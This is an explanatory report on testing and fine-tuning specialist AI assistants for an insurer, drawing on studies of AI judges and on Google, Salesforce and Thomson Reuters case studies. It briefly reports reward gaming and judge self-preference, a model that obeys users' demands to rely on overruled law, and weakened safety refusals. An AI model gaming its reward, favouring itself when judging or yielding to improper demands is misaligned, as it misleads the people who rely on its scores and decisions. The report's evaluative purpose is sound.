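*Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026) shows how a rising score can mislead even without training. AI agents drafted patents, and an AI judge scored each draft out of 10 and suggested improvements. After four rounds of revision, the fastest setup's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71, compared with 6.33 when the agent revised without the judge's comments. The researchers also asked a patent attorney to score 22 drafts on the same criteria.

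| Criterion | Correlation between judge and attorney | Judge's average score minus attorney's |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of figures | 0.83 | +2.6 |
| Strength of disclosure | 0.62 | +3.4 |
| Readiness for filing | 0.21 | +1.6 |
| Strength of claims | 0.10 | +0.1 |
| Resilience during examination | 0.04 | +1.6 |
| Overall | 0.72 | +1.9 |

The overall correlation looks fairly good, but the judge was poor at ranking drafts by the strength of their claims, which define what a patent protects. These figures are rough because they come from one attorney and 22 drafts. Still, an insurer could have the same problem if its judge can assess whether a letter is well organised but not whether it interprets the policy correctly.

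### How far AI judges agree with experts

A judge that played no part in training is a better choice. In some specialist work, AI judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers professional reasoning, the best judges reached a kappa of about 0.60 with experts, compared with 0.59 between two experts. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) In *BenGER* (2026), a judge of German legal answers also reached 0.60 on whether an answer should pass.

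Medicine has the most evidence on how often LLM judges agree with experts. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and compared agreement rates in 13 of them. Judges matched experts 66–96% of the time, with a median of 83%. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found agreement of 0.82–0.93 on structured tasks such as checking documentation, but 0.47–0.71 on diagnosis and safety, where physicians often disagree too.

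These figures depend heavily on which people the researchers asked. One judge in the review by Li and colleagues agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with those of two groups. The average correlation was 0.55 with experts and 0.04 with crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed well among themselves, so consistency within a group doesn't show that the group is judging the right thing. An insurer that reports how well its judge agrees with people should say whether those people were senior adjusters or hired raters.

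A judge can also agree with experts on most items and still miss serious failures. *BIABench* (2026) tests agents that analyse biological images. Its judge agreed with an expert on 97% of critical items but caught only four of the eight critical failures. A judge that passed everything would have agreed on 96%. If the insurer's judge likewise misses half of all rule violations, 300 results with no violations flagged rule out only violation rates above about 2%. Programs should check every rule they can, and adjusters should read the letters to check the rest.

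Many AI judges are also too generous. The judge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) marked 6.4 percentage points higher than expert graders. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests from records of real agent use, combined three judges into a panel that agreed with people on 81% of pass-or-fail decisions. That was better than any single judge, but the panel was still too lenient. The *BenGER* judge, however, had almost no such bias on average. Before applying a pass mark set by adjusters to an AI judge's scores, an organisation should check that the two scales match.

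The insurer can check the judge by having it and the adjusters grade the same 200 letters. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a medical judge against physicians separately for each criterion, and this makes sense for claims too. The sample should include plenty of bad letters and some written by the tuned model. The main *BenGER* judge, when compared with one expert's marks, was an acceptable substitute for a human grader on answers written by people but not on answers written by models.

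### A blind trial with users

Once the assistant has passed these tests, the people who will use it should try it without knowing which model they are using. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has a good design to follow. The researchers took 620 questions that physicians had asked OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, and had 149 physicians compare answers from it and three general assistants. The physicians judged answers to questions in their own specialty, presented in random order with identical formatting. The researchers fixed the analysis in advance.

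The physicians preferred OpenEvidence, whose win rate on accuracy was 25 points higher than its loss rate. AI judges given the same comparisons generally picked the same winner but ranked the other systems differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers.

The trial had weaknesses that an insurer could easily repeat. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. Every system scored higher on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. The questions came from OpenEvidence's own users. An earlier study using questions from ChatGPT found that general assistants did better, and Feng and colleagues suggest that the choice of questions may partly explain the difference. The insurer should draw claims from all its channels and report the results for longer and shorter letters separately.

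Comparisons like these measure what readers prefer, so the insurer also needs a live trial. It can randomly assign new claims to the tuned model or the general assistant, with an adjuster approving every letter before it goes out. Customers can say whether a letter was clear. To check correctness, the insurer should count complaints, reopened claims and adjusters' corrections, including corrected overpayments.

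### After release

A model that passes a test on past claims may do worse when the claims change. Customers may start sending short chat messages, for example, or a hard winter may bring hundreds of claims for frozen pipes. To detect a rise in errors, the insurer can have adjusters check 200 random letters a month. If 5% are normally wrong, they should expect to find about ten errors. If the insurer investigated whenever they found 17 or more, it would have a false alarm in about one month in 40 and would catch a doubling of the error rate in about 80% of months.

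An organisation should test every new rule and then rerun its old tests. If the insurer raises the £5,000 limit to £7,500, it should test claims of £4,900, £6,000 and £7,600.

Gaming can also appear as a cluster of settlements just below the limit, and customers may learn that the words "burst pipe" get a claim paid. Once staff have studied a test claim the model got wrong and fixed the prompt or the training data, that claim is no longer a fair test, so the insurer should keep adding new ones.

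Staff also need a way to intervene when something goes wrong. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends evaluating systems that take actions for recoverability and governability, among other qualities. To test these, the insurer could practise stopping the assistant and reversing a payment.

The provider will eventually retire the parent model. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An insurer relying on the withdrawn model could find its assistant changed overnight. A LoRA adapter fits only the weights it was trained with, so a new parent model requires a newly trained adapter and a full set of tests. Even if the insurer keeps its own copy of an open-weight model, newer general assistants may outperform it, so the insurer should repeat the comparison with the best of them at least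 once a year.

The insurer should run the test twice on the old version before comparing it with its replacement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this kind of check to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. It also sets in advance how far results can differ and still count as equivalent.

The insurer's full list might look like this. The pass marks are invented, and each insurer would have to set its own.

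| Failure | Test that shows it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training adds too little | 340 difficult closed claims, also given to the parent and the best general assistant | Significantly better than both |
| Unusual claims go wrong | 100 rare or new claims, scored separately | No worse than the general assistant |
| The assistant misses facts or new rules | 100 pairs of files with one fact or limit changed | Both decisions right in 95% of pairs |
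| Claims above £5,000 get settled | 3,000 test claims above the limit, checked by a program | No violations, and the payment block stays on |
| Letters invent facts or hide the right of appeal | 300 letters read by adjusters | None |
| The assistant agrees with mistaken customers | 100 claims, with and without the customer's wrong opinion | Same decision in 98% |
| Decisions vary | 100 claims, five wordings each | All five right in 90% |
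| Confidence is misleading | 1,000 closed claims grouped by confidence | At most 2% wrong in any group it settles alone |
| General abilities fade | 960 questions for each ability, also given to the parent | Loss of more than 2 points ruled out |
| Refusals weaken or conduct worsens | Harmful and everyday questions, some laid out as claim files | No more bad replies than the parent |
| Users are worse off | Blind live trial against the general assistant | Fewer corrections, and no more complaints or reopened claims |
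| Quality slips after release | 200 random letters a month, read by adjusters | Fewer than 17 errors |
| The parent model retires | Every test above, on the retrained model | The same marks |

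## Results at Google, Salesforce and Thomson Reuters

Few organisations have published enough about training a model for their own use to show how a plan like the insurer's might turn out. Google, Salesforce and Thomson Reuters did so in 2026. Each was reporting on its own product and had far more money and data than the insurer, but all three gave figures for where their models got worse as well as where they improved.

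### Google's records of its engineers' work

Google keeps billions of lines of code in one repository, much of it built on libraries and tools that only Google uses. Ordinary Gemini was not trained on them. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra et al., 2026) describes how Google trained a version called Gemini for Google on about a trillion tokens of internal data.

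Much of this data consists of corrections. When a reviewer comments on some code and the author changes the code in response, the original code and the comment become the request, and the change becomes the reply. Google also logs snapshots of files as engineers edit them. If a program fails to build at one snapshot and builds at a later one, the edits in between show how to fix the error. This produced millions of examples that nobody had to label.

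Google then used instruction tuning, combining Gemini's usual examples with examples of Google's own. Employee volunteers checked some of Google's examples. Others came from logs showing whether an engineer had accepted, rejected or rewritten the model's suggestion.

In September 2025 Google ran a blind trial that randomly gave 29,000 developers either Gemini for Google or the ordinary version. The analysis covered seven full working days, and nearly all usage was of models based on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

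| Measure | Gemini for Google compared with ordinary Gemini |
|---|---|
| Iterations needed in a conversation | −23.1% |
| Time per turn | −8.9% |
| Blocks of suggested code accepted | +4.5% |
| Code changes submitted using the assistant | +11% to +14% |
| Accepted code that survived into the final submission | +16.8% |

These are relative changes. For example, if 60% of accepted code had survived with ordinary Gemini, about 70% would have survived with the tuned model. Kini and colleagues don't publish the actual percentages.

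This is unusually good evidence because Google assigned the models at random and measured real work. But the blinding was imperfect, as some developers in the control group complained that quality had dropped and looked for ways to get Gemini for Google back. They had evidently used it before and may have developed habits that suited it, which could have exaggerated the measured difference. But any who switched back would have made that difference too small.

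The trial also can't show whether Google needed to train a model. Developers using ordinary Gemini needed more turns to get internal build rules and imports right, but retrieval might supply that kind of information. Kini and colleagues left out a comparison with retrieval for brevity. They also ruled out LoRA, arguing that its small matrices couldn't absorb a trillion tokens, but reported no test of this.

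Google first took Gemini at the end of its pretraining and trained it further on the internal data, which caused severe forgetting. In the next version, Google started from an earlier checkpoint, before the last phase of pretraining, and mixed in some of Gemini's original training data.

| Version | Data science | Code from a description | Competitive programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 45.8 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
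| Continued from the end of pretraining | 11.9 | 36.3 | 1.3 |
| Earlier branching point, with original data mixed in | 39.0 | 70.3 | 12.0 |

The changes recovered 80% of the loss in data science, 89% in writing code from a description and 70% in competitive programming. Google made both changes at once, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The finished model still scored 16% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but its other scores outside coding ranged from 6% lower to 4% higher. It scored 5% higher on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software bugs.

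Two of Google's mistakes could easily happen in a smaller project. Google put data into internal formats, which caused problems later in training, and had to go back to the formats Gemini had already been trained on. It also added examples of reasoning and tool use to the early data, hoping to improve reasoning, but these made the finished model worse at calling tools.

### How Salesforce turns specifications into practice customers

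Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service. Its model, Koa, has to choose the right tool in a business system, give it the right information and finish the customer's task. Chen, Niu and colleagues (*Salesforce Koa*, 2026) trained it with GRPO, starting from Nemotron-3-Super-120B, an open-weight model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

The training tasks come from specifications that Salesforce already uses to set up its AI agents. A specification lists the kinds of request an agent handles, the tools available for each, the information each tool needs and the procedure to follow. A program converts this into a map of the workflow. A simulation then adds a scenario, which sets what the customer needs, and a persona, which sets how they behave. Koa joins the conversation at the opening request or partway through.

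The insurer could write a specification with one tool for looking up policies and another for checking payments. A simulated customer might ask whether the stained ceiling is covered, how to appeal, when an earlier payment will arrive and who will call back. The customer might also lose patience after the refusal.

A fixed model with about 30 billion parameters plays the customer, makes up the tools' responses and judges the finished conversation. It marks each of the customer's questions as resolved or unresolved:

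reward = questions resolved / questions asked

If Koa resolves three of the four questions above, it earns a reward of 0.75. It earns nothing if it makes the same tool call twice in a row. The judge is instructed to count a question about the customer's own records as resolved only when the answer is based on a successful tool call, so Koa can't earn the reward by inventing a payment date. Salesforce also used simpler tasks in which a program, rather than a judge, checks whether Koa's actions leave the database in the right state.

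People wrote the specifications and labelled one of the test sets, but the training used no human preferences. Practice conversations therefore need little human work. However, Koa may learn to suit a simulated customer who is easier to satisfy than a real one, and the judge may miss this because the same model plays the customer.

### Koa's gains and the uncertainty in them

Salesforce's main test has 97 tasks, and a model passes a task only if it meets every requirement. Koa passed 87% of the tasks, compared with 79% for its parent model and 91% for GPT-5.5, which Salesforce hadn't tuned. The scores for each business area imply that Koa passed 84 tasks and its parent 77. Four of the seven extra passes were in field service. In customer service, the area closest to claims handling, Koa and its parent each passed 10 of 13 tasks.

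If the two models had worked on separate random sets of 97 tasks, the standard error of the difference between 87% and 79% would be:

√[(0.87 × 0.13 + 0.79 × 0.21) / 97] = 0.054

The gain of 0.08 is about 1.5 standard errors, and equally good models would differ by at least that much roughly one time in seven. Both models attempted the same tasks, so the evidence could be stronger than this, depending on which tasks each one passed. If Koa passed everything its parent passed and seven more, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 2% of the time. If it gained 13 tasks and lost 6, the figure would be about 17%. Salesforce doesn't report which tasks each model passed.

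Koa trained first on public and synthetic tasks, then on tasks built from Salesforce's own specifications. The next table shows its results after each stage and after the compression that made it cheaper to run. BFCL is a public benchmark for tool use.

| Version | Successful tool calls, human-labelled test | Successful tool calls, synthetic test | BFCL overall | BFCL, recognising that no tool applies |
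|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.819 | 0.846 | 64.7 | 71.7 |
| After public and synthetic tasks | 0.825 | 0.845 | 66.6 | 71.7 |
| After Salesforce's own tasks | 0.842 | 0.845 | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| Compressed for use | 0.848 | 0.847 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The second stage raised the share of successful calls on the human-labelled test from 0.825 to 0.842 and made no difference on the synthetic test. Compression stores the weights less precisely, so it shouldn't improve a model, but it raised the share of correct tool names on the human-labelled test from 0.948 to 0.966. Differences of a point or two on this test, including the second stage's gain, could therefore be noise.

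The fall in recognising that no tool applies is much larger. An assistant with this weakness might look up a payment when the customer only wants to know how to turn off the water. The Salesforce tasks probably contributed, perhaps because they included too few requests that no tool could handle. Rewarding answers based on tool calls could also encourage unnecessary calls, but the first stage used the same kind of reward without causing the problem. Chen and colleagues describe an exercise that might help, in which the simulation withholds a tool the customer needs and the model must explain the limitation or ask for more information.

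They also compared instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, training two copies of the parent on public and synthetic data.

| Test | Parent | Instruction tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2-bench, customer service conversations | 68.6 | 70.0 | 69.4 |
| BFCL, tasks with several turns | 54.1 | 53.3 | 59.5 |
| BFCL, recognising that no tool applies | 71.7 | 67.9 | 71.7 |
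| Salesforce's single-turn test | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Salesforce chose reinforcement learning because most of its work takes several turns, but the table doesn't show which method is better. To avoid forgetting, Salesforce ran the instruction tuning at a peak learning rate of 0.00000005, a hundredth of the lowest rate in the forgetting experiments by Joshi and colleagues. The two methods also used different synthetic data. The parent model had already been through reinforcement learning, so Salesforce warns that the result might differ for another starting model.

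### Thomson Reuters moves beyond light tuning

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax software as well as news, began with an approach closer to the insurer's plan. Lorica, who interviewed its chief technology officer, Joel Hron, for The Data Exchange's *Why Build Your Own AI Model When Frontier Models Already Exist?* (2026), reports that the company first tried simple LoRA tuning, which made the models better at the tasks they were trained on but worse at others.

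*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company then built a model of the same name from Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight general assistant. The researchers first adjusted the model's political and social values, then trained it on 200 billion tokens. About a third of these were the company's documents, a third rewritten versions of them and a third general text. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports that by August 2026 it had used less than a tenth of its content for this kind of training.

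To limit forgetting, they averaged the weights from before and after this stage:

merged weights = (1 − m) × weights before + m × weights after

A small m keeps the model close to its starting point, much like scaling down a LoRA change. The researchers had also tried LoRA, lower learning rates and shorter training, which all reduced forgetting but reduced what the model learned about law by a similar amount. The model forgot less and learned more about law when they trained it hard and then kept only a small part of the change.

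The researchers skipped a separate instruction-tuning stage because it had quickly damaged the model's general abilities, even with varied data. Instead they used DPO with an added supervised loss, then reinforcement learning in which AI judges scored replies against rubrics that experts had written or refined, and programs checked whether the cited sources existed. When they trained a smaller version of Thomson this way, the share of its claims that a cited source directly supported rose from 47% to 65%.

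| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 benchmark scores | 73.0 | 78.5 |
| Legal work | 73.3 | 78.4 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 75.3 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 97.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 60.3 |
| Legal research, completeness | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Legal research, claims supported by sources | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The overall average makes the improvement look broader than it was. The scores for political neutrality and long documents account for just over half of the gain, and the other 22 scores rose by an average of 2.9 points.

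The fall in robustness matters more for an organisation with strict rules. The robustness score combines two tests. The first measures whether the model notices that a legal question lacks essential facts, and Thomson's score on it rose from 52.7 to 57.9. The second measures whether the model refuses a user's instruction to rely on an overruled precedent. If the robustness score is a simple average of the two, Thomson's score on the second test fell from about 81 to 63. A claims assistant with the same fault might correctly identify the exclusion for slow leaks but still write an approval letter when a customer demands one.

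The first stage, on values, also shows that a narrow safety test can miss damage. During development, the share of unsafe requests the model refused fell by only 0.8 points. But the model passed only 79% of a later set of 11,167 prompts, which also covered false claims, privacy and jailbreaks, compared with 96% for Qwen. The later stages raised its pass rate to 93%. An AI judge graded these replies, and nobody had checked its grades against human ones.

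### The lawyers' blind comparison

Thomson Reuters also asked 35 attorney editors to compare Thomson with five general assistants from OpenAI and Anthropic. The editors wrote 3,035 requests based on their daily work and didn't know which system had produced each reply. On legal requests, they preferred Thomson in 54–64% of comparisons and the other system in 26–33%. They rated Thomson's answers as more complete and more useful, but about equally sound in law.

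This result reflects whole systems, so it provides little evidence about the training. Thomson could search the company's legal databases and Reuters news, while its rivals had only the web. In a separate comparison, the lawyers preferred the full system in 57% of legal requests and a version without the legal tools in 24%. Much of Thomson's advantage may therefore have come from retrieval. SiliconANGLE likewise reports that, in the company's internal tests, Thomson was broadly competitive with leading models when all had only the web, and equal or slightly better when connected to company content. A fairer test of the training would compare Thomson with untuned Qwen using the same databases.

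The researchers tested one alternative to training, in which untuned Qwen wrote three answers and then combined them into a fourth. This raised Qwen's average on four groups of tests by 6.1 points to 71.2, almost the same as the 71.9 that Thomson scored with a single answer. The method takes about four times as much computation per request.

### What carried over and what it cost

| | Google | Salesforce | Thomson Reuters |
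|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Gemini, before the end of pretraining | Open-weight general assistant | Open-weight general assistant |
| Main gain over the untuned model | 17% better code survival | 87% of tasks passed, up from 79% | Legal score of 78.4, up from 73.3 |
| Notable loss | 16% lower on Humanity's Last Exam | 9 points lower at recognising that no tool applies | 6 points lower on robustness |
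| What people supplied for training | Code reviews, edits and checked examples | Specifications | Questions, rubrics and corrected answers |
| Computing | Not published | 40 large GPUs | Under $450,000 for the final run |

Some skills carried over to tasks outside the companies' own data. Google's model improved on several public coding tests, and the first stage of Salesforce's training helped with public tasks that take several turns. But all three models also got worse in some way, often one that the company's main measure of success didn't cover.

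None of the three companies relied mainly on the original form of RLHF. Google trained its models largely on records of ordinary work. Thomson Reuters used the most deliberate human feedback. Its experts wrote questions, corrected answers and refined rubrics, but AI judges gave most of the scores. It also found that using reward models to pick the best of several open-ended answers achieved only 15% of the possible gain, whereas combining the answers achieved about 40%.

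At Thomson Reuters, the final training run accounted for about 1% of the $40 million total cost. Most of the money went on research, engineering and experiments that the company can reuse. Lorica counts a core team of about 30 scientists and engineers, with more than 3,000 legal and tax experts to draw on. Salesforce gives no total cost, and its model still passed fewer tasks than GPT-5.5, so its case for training rests largely on control of the model and the cost of running it.

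### What the insurer could copy

The insurer can't get an unfinished copy of Gemini and doesn't have a trillion tokens. Some services sell access to earlier checkpoints. Reddit, for example, used Amazon's Nova Forge, according to Lorica. But several of the methods the three companies used need much less.

Combining several answers requires no training, so the insurer could try it first on the eight claims that its prompt and retrieval couldn't fix. It could also start saving each of the assistant's drafts with the adjuster's comment and the corrected letter, at almost no extra cost. Each set would be the same kind of example that Google took from code reviews.

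Salesforce's simulated customers would suit the insurer's written procedures. The simulated requests should include plenty that need no tool, and adjusters should read some of the conversations to check whether the judge marks them sensibly. The insurer could start with a much smaller model, as Salesforce did when developing its method.

Small models are less reliable for choosing the mix of training data. Google picked its mix using small models, then applied it to larger ones. Thomson Reuters found that the best mix for its small model would have done worse on its large model than a mix its staff had chosen by hand. If the insurer experiments on a small model, it should repeat the last few comparisons on the model it plans to use.

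Thomson Reuters also has a cheap way to reject a bad AI judge before training. The judge scores several replies to the same request, and scores each reply more than once:

signal-to-noise ratio = spread between different replies / spread between repeated scores of one reply

Suppose the underlying scores of different claim letters have a standard deviation of 0.2, but repeated scores of the same letter have a standard deviation of 0.4. The ratio is 0.5, so the judge's inconsistency would affect training more than real differences between the letters. Even a high ratio wouldn't show that the judge is right, so the insurer's adjusters would still need to check the scores.

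The insurer could also limit where it uses the model. Thomson handles only 5–10% of the AI work in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, and general assistants do much of the rest. Thomson Reuters (2026) chose to deploy it first to review large sets of documents, where there is a clear standard of accuracy. Similarly, the insurer might use its model to read plumbers' reports and record the cause of each leak, and use a general assistant to write to the customer.
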